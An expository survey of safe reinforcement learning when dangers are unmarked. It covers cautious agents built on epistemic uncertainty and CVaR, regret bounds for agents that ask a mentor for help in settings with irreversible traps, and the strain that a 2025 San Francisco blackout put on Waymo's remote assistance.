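# Learning safe behaviour in reinforcement learning under hidden or unseen risks

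## Acting safely when nothing has marked the danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep agents from doing serious harm, both while they learn and when they are in use. Most of its methods assume that someone has already described the danger. The problem is harder when the agent meets a danger that no reward, rule or warning has marked.

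*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a car that learned to drive on dry roads and now encounters snow for the first time. Snow makes the road more hazardous and also changes how it looks, so the car's experience becomes a poor guide just when mistakes become more serious. A sensible human driver slows down, even one who has never skidded. Current learning algorithms do not learn to do this by themselves, and no manufacturer can prepare a car for every condition in advance.

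### States, rewards and policies

The standard model of a task like driving is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state (its position, its speed, what the cameras show), takes an action (brake, steer left) and receives a reward. Transition probabilities then determine which state comes next. "Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state.

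A good policy earns a lot of reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its original value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Kaelbling and colleagues give an equivalent interpretation, in which the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, which suits one-off decisions.

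Regret measures how much reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best possible one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead compare the agent with a mentor, a trusted supervisor who, when asked, demonstrates the action they would take in the current state. The paper uses "catastrophe" only for an irreparable error, such as a car crash, which good driving afterwards cannot make up for. Nearly all learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, and this assumption justifies letting an algorithm try every behaviour to see what happens.

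To study the snow problem, Mohammedalamen and colleagues divide the agent's world into two MDPs. The agent receives rewards in the familiar MDP but has never received any in the novel one, where the researchers do not define a reward function. (Monitored MDPs soften this split, because a reward exists at every step even though the agent does not always see it.) Without rewards, the researchers cannot score the agent in the novel setting, so they have to look at what it does and judge whether it is being cautious. This is easy for a car that slows down but could be contentious in a more complex task.

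They study how the agent first responds, before any adaptation. They assume the train-and-deploy pattern, which they describe as the most common one for current AI systems. The agent trains with rewards, then is deployed with no further rewards or changes to its policy. Many other researchers study how quickly an agent adapts after some experience of a new setting, but the car may get that experience by skidding. Even an agent that never stops learning has to rely on what it learned before when it first encounters snow.

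### Not knowing the die, and not knowing the roll

An agent can be uncertain in two ways. Somebody about to roll a die does not know which number will come up, which is aleatoric uncertainty. They may also not know whether the die is loaded, which is epistemic uncertainty. A thousand practice rolls would show them whether the die is loaded, but they still would not know which number would come up next.

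The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model used. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is ordinarily a matter of chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would become epistemic. The distinction is still useful for the car on snow. How a particular patch of ice will affect a tyre is partly luck, but the car could have learned from experience how snow affects driving in general.

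Most tools for making an agent risk-averse address risk that comes from chance. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. Suppose a fast journey has ten equally likely returns of 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 2 and −30, where −30 is a crash. The mean is 3.9. The CVaR at the 20% level is the average of the two worst returns, (2 − 30)/2 = −14. At the 10% level it is −30, and at 100% it equals the mean. If a slow journey always returns 3, its mean is 3 and so is its CVaR at every level. A car that maximises the mean will therefore drive fast, and one that maximises CVaR at the 20% level will drive slowly.

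Optimising CVaR also gives some protection against misjudged probabilities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR at level α equals the worst expected result an adversary can produce by changing the world's transition probabilities, provided it multiplies the probability of any whole course of events by at most 1/α. Their proof is for costs; with rewards, the bad tail is the low one. At α = 20%, the limit is a factor of five. The adversary can raise the probability of the crash from 10% to 50% and do the same for the next-worst journey, which again gives an average of −14.

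Multiplying the probabilities of bad outcomes doesn't protect an agent against outcomes that its model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. This limit is clearest in a task with no randomness, such as the one Mohammedalamen and colleagues use. The agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always gives 0.25. After training, the agent sees a picture of a boot. The natural choice is the eleventh action, which has always given a reward, but an agent that follows a single neural network's reward predictions picks it less than 2% of the time on pictures of clothing. The network extrapolates from digits to boots, and the agent passes over the eleventh action if the network predicts a reward above 0.25 for any of the other ten.

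Applying CVaR to randomness in outcomes does not change the ranking of the actions here, because each action has only one predicted outcome, and the average of the worst 20% of a single number is that number. The agent should instead account for uncertainty in its predictions.

### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

One way to represent that doubt is an ensemble, a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Here each member is a reward model, a network that predicts the reward of an action in a state. The members agree on digits, where they have all fitted the same rewards, but they may disagree on a boot. Many different reward functions match the digit data equally well but differ on other inputs, and a network's random start helps determine which one it learns.

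The eleventh action is an exception because its reward is constant, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues explained in the first version of their paper, from 2021. If training favours small weights even slightly, as is common, every network learns to ignore the image for that action and output the constant. The networks' predictions for that action then match even when the image shows a boot.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the choice. Say five reward models look at the boot and evaluate two of the actions:

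| Action | Five predicted rewards | Mean | Average of the worst two (CVaR at 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a "3" | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Eleventh action | 0.25 from all five | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent that chooses by the mean labels the boot a 3, while one that chooses by CVaR takes the eleventh action. CVaR is computed here over possible reward functions, rather than over possible journeys as in the driving example.

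Other researchers had already applied CVaR to what the agent does not know. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it over the agent's belief about which MDP it is in, so that the agent maximises its average performance across the worst share of the worlds it considers possible. *RACER* (2024), on fast driving with fewer crashes, argues that agents should be particularly conservative during training about risk that comes from missing data or a model that has not yet converged. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, note that many earlier methods guard against either uncertainty about the MDP or randomness within it, and construct policies averse to both. If a method guards against both but cannot tell them apart, the agent also avoids gambles whose odds it knows. Mohammedalamen and colleagues criticise methods that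 learn a whole distribution of returns without separating the sources of uncertainty for this reason.

Researchers disagree about how to define and measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, gives the example of a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to the minimum if defined by how many plausible models remain. If it is defined as distance from the training data, the example doesn't give enough information to tell. The paper also cites experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a range of methods, including ensembles,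 so in practice the two estimates measured much the same thing.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes confusion about uncertainty to the use of two words for many distinct quantities. One of the misleading claims it lists is important for caution, that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs outside the training data. It is reasonable to expect this of an ensemble, but it isn't guaranteed, because five networks can all make the same mistake about boots. The digit task avoids part of this problem because it has no randomness that an estimator could confuse with ignorance, but the networks can still share mistakes.

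### A working definition of caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as risk aversion towards the epistemic uncertainty that remains after repeated interaction with the environment. They base this definition on three things people do in unfamiliar settings: seek extra oversight when it is available, choose the action whose outcome they are sure of when several seem similarly promising, and prefer situations in which a mistake would have less serious consequences. In the snow, the car might hand control to a human driver, choose the action whose effects are most certain, or slow down.

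An agent has to learn caution through repeated interaction. Without experience, it knows equally little about every action, so it has no grounds for preferring the brake to the accelerator. It has to learn which actions are dependable before it can fall back on them.

Robustness to epistemic uncertainty is not enough to make an agent cautious, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues warned in a footnote to the 2021 version. Caution also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. If the five models in the table had agreed that the boot was a 3, even the most risk-averse rule available would have classified it as a 3. A designer could shape the agent's beliefs so that it is uncertain in the right situations, but the designer would still be supplying the safety knowledge.

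The definition is also broader than their experiments, in which they study uncertainty about rewards only and take the transition probabilities as known. When a tyre loses its grip, the transitions change, because the same action now leads to a different state. The method does not yet handle this part of the snow example that motivates the work.

### What older formulations leave open

The most widely used formulation in safe reinforcement learning, the constrained MDP, adds a cost function *c* and a limit *d* to an MDP. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost does not exceed *d*. The designer doesn't have to combine safety and reward into a single number, but someone still has to specify what the cost function should penalize.

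*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of eight simulated robot tasks with five types of cost: hitting or entering hazards, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a restricted limb, and leaving a permitted region. An agent counts as safe if its cost over an episode stays under 25. These tasks are useful for testing whether an algorithm can respect a limit it has been given, but they don't test whether it could have guessed the limit. Similarly, a speed limit chosen for dry tarmac would assign no cost to a car travelling at the permitted speed on ice. A shield, which blocks actions judged unsafe before they take effect, also needs some basis for that judgement.

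Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about the theory, noting that some proofs assume the agent knows the exact safety constraint from the start, while others assume it already has a fully safe policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) is a partial exception, since it treats the cost function as unknown and infers it from human preferences. People no longer have to write the formula, but they still have to indicate what is dangerous, and a cost function learned on dry roads has to extrapolate to snow just as a reward function does.

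*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that must either predict accurately, to within a set tolerance, or answer "I don't know". It may give that answer only a limited number of times, and each time it then observes the outcome, possibly with noise. In the paper's example, a traveller moves through a small network of roads, where each road's cost is a weighted sum of three features with fixed but unknown weights. If a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and a road with [1, 0, 0] costs 1, the traveller can subtract to find that a road with [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. The learner can also tell that these data don't determine the cost of a road with [0, 0, 1].

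The car seems to need this ability to recognise what it doesn't know, but it also needs a way to decide what to do next. Li and colleagues have the traveller assume provisionally that the unknown road is free, which encourages it to explore. This optimism is right where the worst result is a slightly longer trip, and it leads the traveller to the cheapest route. On snow it would be reckless. The framework leaves its user to decide whether the learner should approach the unknown or avoid it. In the digit task, a designer could add the rule "when in doubt, take action eleven", but no such simple rule exists where no action is safe everywhere. The learner also relies on receiving an answer after it flags something as unknown, and a deployed agent without rewards receives none.

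In partially observable tasks, the agent cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from observations. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) introduced the best-known example, the Tiger problem, to show how an agent can act to gain information. The agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, opening the right door gives a reward of +10 and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

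Opening a door at random has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one growl from the left, the right-hand door is safe with probability 0.85, but opening it still has an expected value of −6.5. After two growls from the left and none from the right, the probability rises to about 0.97 and the expected value to about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until two more growls have come from one side than from the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five.

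This behaviour looks cautious, but it comes from ordinary reward maximisation, with no special aversion to risk. It works because the agent knows everything about the problem except which door hides the tiger, and it can give up some reward to listen and find out. The car can see the snow, but it has never observed a reward for driving on it, and looking for longer will not provide one. One could formally treat the unknown reward function as a hidden state, like the tiger's location. But listening would be worthless because no observation would give information about that function. The policy that maximises expected reward would then act on the average of the agent's beliefs, which in the table above means calling the boot a 3.

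Mohammedalamen and colleagues draw the contrast by classifying all uncertainty in partially observable tasks as aleatoric. That label is debatable, since the tiger's position is a fact the agent could learn. The contrast holds without the label, because an agent can reduce its uncertainty about the tiger by observing more, while a deployed agent can't do the same for an unrewarded setting.

Researchers have pursued three broad approaches. Designers can specify the danger through a cost function or a list of forbidden actions, in which case the agent's safety depends on how well they foresaw the dangers. The agent can ask for help, but it must recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, and a competent mentor must be available. Or the agent can learn caution from its own uncertainty, as in the k-of-N method, which repeatedly samples N reward models and improves the policy on the k under which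 it performs worst.

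## What can be proved when the agent may ask for help

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from its observations which is which, however much computing power it has. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version with two possible worlds. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while using action *b* even once sends the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. If an algorithm starts with *a* with probability p, then over T steps it loses at least about (1 − p)T on average in the first world and pT in the second. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more. So even with only two possible worlds, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret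 will become small relative to its running time.

Kosoy calls the state with no way out a trap. The car on snow is in a similar position if continuing at full speed could be fine or end in a crash.

### The danger of trying everything

One response is to settle for a weaker guarantee, asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers possible, it eventually acts as well as any policy could from the position it has reached. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no other policy would do better from there.

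Even asymptotic optimality is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that cannot rule out any environment a computer program could describe. They proved that if such an agent is asymptotically optimal, it will carry out every computable plan of action, of any length, infinitely often from any situation that keeps recurring.

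The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent carries out some plan exactly seven times and then never again. There is a computable world that matches the real one except that an eighth attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both and never makes the eighth attempt. It is therefore not optimal in the imagined world, which contradicts the guarantee. The proof requires that the real world offer no route to near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one could reasonably stop exploring.

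If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability 1% each time it is tried, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction at some point becomes impossible to bring about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. Even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm, so an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself would have lost much of its ability to act. Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker version of this result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

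The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents with the guarantee. An agent without the guarantee can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that always has a safe action yielding 1/2. A second action yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never yield 1. Early on, one try is worthwhile. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never yield 1 rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, even though the agent might miss the higher reward forever without finding out.

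### Assumptions that make learning possible

Any useful guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups, the most common being that the agent can recover from every error. Some proofs assume the agent is returned to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume it can get from any state to any other. Less obviously, criteria such as asymptotic optimality also assume recovery, because they measure the agent's performance only from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as a success. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sufficiently general settings of this type eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering traps is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot whose simulator misses important details of the real world.

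Proofs in the second group give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, while those in the third rely on outside help. Kosoy argues for outside help by noting that people already have the relevant knowledge for any task a person can do. The difficulty is transferring it to the machine. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally, but a person can still show what they would do.

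If the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven and which to Hell, asking for help solves the Heaven or Hell problem at once. It is harder to design an agent that rarely asks. An agent that always asks performs exactly as well as its mentor and never becomes any more useful.

### How asking too little leads to disaster

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of finishing without a catastrophe.

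The product makes the usual standard in learning theory too weak, because that standard lets total regret grow as long as the average per step goes to zero. If the risk per step were 1/√T over T steps, the average would go to zero as T increased, but an agent running for 10,000 steps would face a 1% risk at each step and almost certainly fail. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* excess risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as the number of steps grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

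The agent in this model never sees a payoff, just as people who drive too fast on ice find out whether they crashed but not how likely a crash was. Its only feedback is the mentor's action in the states where it asks for help, so it receives no signal that something is dangerous.

In general, an agent cannot both ask for help rarely and guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be perfectly safe. This is true even if the agent knows the whole sequence of situations in advance.

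The proof uses situations drawn at random from the line between 0 and 1, which is divided into many equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. The proof assumes a limit on how quickly risk can change, so the risk of the wrong action is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges. Narrow sections therefore contain only small risks.

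The proof uses more sections than the agent has questions, so that most sections never receive one, but fewer sections than steps, so that the total risk stays high. Suppose the agent runs for 100 million steps and asks 10,000 questions, and risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. With a million sections, at least 99% never receive a question, and the agent has to guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong action carries an average risk of one in four million. Its probability of surviving all 100 million steps is then about four in a million. With 100 million sections, each risk would be a hundred times smaller, and the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%.

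### Borrowing an answer from a similar state

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The safe action can flip from one section to the next in any pattern, and the number of sections grows with the time horizon. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and that the agent knows this class.

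The VC dimension measures how simple a class of policies is. It is the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Rules of the form "brake whenever the temperature is below some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can fit either action at a single temperature but can never brake at 5 degrees and not at −5. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states arrive with some randomness, so that the environment cannot concentrate too much probability on a few of them. If an adversary may choose every state exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even simple threshold rules fail.

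The agent also needs to transfer what it learns from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. Write μ(s, a) for the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, and π(s) for the mentor's action there. Then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where L is a constant and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The left-hand side compares two actions in the *same* state s, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in s′. If the states are close, borrowing the answer costs little. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

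Whether this assumption is plausible depends on how the agent represents its situation. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a representation that recorded size as a plain number would violate the assumption. A better representation would place the two spots far apart. Likewise, the car's representation must place dry tarmac and black ice far apart, even though they look alike on camera. The agent only needs to know how far the current state is from the nearest relevant one in its memory, not the representation itself or the value of L.

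Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's action meant certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible even when the VC dimension is finite and states arrive at random.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a familiarity test. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the agent searches its memory of earlier requests for help for the nearest state in which the mentor took *that same action*. If that state is farther than a threshold ε from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. So if the learner proposes accelerating on snow and the mentor has only ever braked there, the agent asks, even though it has been in a similar state before. In Heaven or Hell its memory starts empty, so it asks before its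 first move.

The test limits the harm of any one mistake to Lε, and the learner limits the number of mistakes. Other agents use different rules for when to ask. For instance, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) asks when its predicted future reward falls below a threshold.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets could avoid catastrophe and still earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. The later paper with Liévano-Karim shows that it can, through three reductions that each turn a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

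The first starts with a learner that receives the mentor's answer at every step. If the mentor's policy is in the known class and the states arrive with some randomness, it makes at most on the order of d log T mistakes over T steps, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The agent cannot ask that often, so it queries the mentor at random on about k of the T steps and learns only from those answers. This raises its expected number of mistakes by a factor of at most about T/k.

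The second reduction adds the familiarity test. Each remaining mistake then contributes at most Lε to the excess risk, so the total is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The agent must ask roughly (1/ε)^n extra questions when states have n dimensions, because it has to build up a set of answers that covers the state space.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent visits. The second measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. An agent in Hell might have enormous regret of the second kind even if it acts perfectly.

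The proof limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's by using the fact that the agent never sees payoffs. The agent's behaviour therefore cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalisation. Applying the guarantee to payoffs that encode certain transition probabilities gives a limit on the drift. A small drift can reduce the reward at every later step, so the bound on reward regret is about T times the bound on excess risk. The total risk has to go to zero because, if it stayed constant, regret could grow in proportion to T.

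For the final theorem, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The reward regret and the number of questions then both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for how widely the states are spread. Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero as T grows.

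The following figures assume a run of T = 10^8 steps with one-dimensional states and ignore constants. The agent asks the mentor about 10^6 questions, on 1% of steps. Its learner makes about 100 mistakes, and the threshold of 0.0001 limits the harm of each, so the total excess risk is about 1%. Multiplied by T, this gives a regret of up to 10^6, or 1% of the maximum reward. The familiarity test accounts for only about 10,000 of the questions. The rest are random checks, mostly in states the agent already considers familiar.

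The figures get worse quickly as dimensions are added:

| Dimensions of the state (n) | Threshold ε for T = 10^8 | Share of steps with a question for T = 10^8 | Steps needed to bring that share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 5% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 22% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 43% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 91% | 10^404 |

With ten dimensions, halving how often the agent asks for help takes a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions, n, is large. These are upper bounds, so a particular agent might do much better, and n is the dimension of a good representation rather than the number of pixels in a camera image. The bounds also assume that the agent starts with no data. Plaut and colleagues expect that initial data could improve the bounds significantly.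 For example, a car with years of recorded driving would not have to ask its mentor about every kind of road.

This growth occurs because learning in a large continuous space is slow, even without traps. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 in a setting where every error is recoverable.

The agent in the earlier paper had to ask more questions, on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). At 10^8 steps, this is about 5% of steps for one dimension and 65% for ten. In return, the bound on excess risk was tighter, at about 0.2% instead of 1% in the one-dimensional case. A designer who cares much more about avoiding catastrophe than about saving the mentor's time might prefer the older settings.

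The theorem shows that such an agent can exist, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that it must build a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, which takes a lot of computation.

### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut's agent aims to match its mentor. If the mentor drives safely but takes a long route, an agent that also takes the long route satisfies the guarantee. Two earlier approaches can do better, under different assumptions.

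Kosoy's agent can act for itself or delegate a step to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions meets both conditions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and each describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent knows the reward of every state, but not where its actions will lead.

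From time to time the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action it checks the other hypotheses that remain plausible. The advisor never takes unsafe actions, so an action it might take under every one of these hypotheses is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. The agent delegates to the advisor if there is at least one hypothesis under which the advisor would never take the action. It then sees what the advisor does and what happens next, and updates its beliefs. The agent learns from the advisor's behaviour which actions are safe, and works out for itself which of them is best.

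Kosoy measures time by the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Regret relative to the best possible policy grows no faster than about H^(3/4), and the number of delegated steps grows as about H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10^8 gives a regret of at most about 10^6 and only about 100 delegated steps.

However, one of the ignored factors is large. With N hypotheses, the worst-case bounds grow at least as fast as N^(3/2). For N = 100, this multiplies the regret bound by 1,000, to 10^9, which is more than the total reward available, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing it back down to 1% of the available reward would take a horizon of about 10^20, and describing how roads and drivers behave would take far more than 100 hypotheses. Kosoy also assumes finitely many states, so with enough time the agent could ask about each of them, but a real car never sees exactly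 the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues avoid both restrictions, but they need a measure of similarity and give up the guarantee of beating the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to its mentor. Mentee holds beliefs about every computable environment and about the mentor's policy, and the more it expects to learn by handing over control, the more likely it is to do so. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

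A simplified version of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that give a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

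Mentee's guarantee is weaker than it may look, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current situation. An agent that has already fallen into a trap can therefore still satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues make clear that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

### Knowing when to ask

The familiarity test in Plaut's algorithm is the part most likely to fail in practice. The proof assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist.

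In the one-dimensional example above, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, and the total risk stays near 1% only because each mistake happens close to a state where the mentor took the same action. Suppose instead that the learner is just as good, but the detector treats fresh snow as ordinary road and each mistake carries a 10% risk. The agent would then have about a 0.003% chance of surviving all 100.

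Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that in the video game CoinRun, two established kinds of novelty detector did no better than asking for help at random. The agent had to notice a small change, which was that a coin had moved from its usual place. Such changes are hard to detect because the importance of a detail depends on the goal, and the training data may not determine the goal. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant. If its measure of distance from the training data ignored vases, the robot would have no reason to ask for help.

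### When the mentor is busy, absent or wrong

In these models the mentor always answers immediately. A real mentor may be responsible for many agents, which may all become uncertain at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Their requests spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

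A low average rate of questions does not prevent many agents from asking at the same time. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently of one another, about ten need it at any moment. But if a blackout makes all 1,000 uncertain at once, a team of twenty mentors cannot keep up. The theorems limit the total number of questions one agent asks over a long run, and don't limit how many a fleet asks in the same minute. Unfamiliar situations are especially likely to cause such spikes, because whatever is new to one car is usually new to every car running the same software.

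Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars' software did not appear to be at fault (Fortune, 2025). He called the problem an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo later paused service and has since been giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for help, but it only addresses a kind of novelty the company has already seen.

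Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents per supervisor, and that people may respond too slowly. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings if they cannot at least partly supervise them, but he expects commercial pressure to push companies to deploy such agents anyway.

The mentor must also be competent. Plaut's guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so if the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, the agent's chance may be 10% plus a small excess. Kosoy's method depends even more on the mentor, because the agent treats everything the mentor might do as safe and so adopts any fatal habit the mentor has. None of these algorithms checks whether the mentor is familiar with the situation, and a human driver from a hot country might be as new to snow as the car is.

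A mentor who demonstrates actions can keep the agent away from dangers that they might miss if they only approved or vetoed the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they would not recognise the danger when shown it. An agent that explores only through the mentor's actions avoids such sequences while exploring.

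If no mentor is available, a safe option to do nothing can replace some of the help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent choose at each step between abstaining, which always earns 0, and committing to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

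Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar inputs infinite. Their more cautious algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and not where its evidence already shows that committing is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero when the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

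They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will go to zero if every input is far from anything familiar and that distance grows with the length of the run. The agent cannot explore safely, so it should always abstain, even if committing would have been fine. Abstaining also has to be harmless. The obvious way for a car to abstain is to stop, but in San Francisco the cars that stopped to wait for an answer were part of the problem.

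## Proofs about agents that expect the worst of anything new

Plaut's familiarity test needs a measure of how similar two situations are. Another approach needs neither that measure nor a list of dangers. The designer gives the agent beliefs broad enough that it expects anything unprecedented might be disastrous, so it avoids unprecedented situations or hands control to a mentor.

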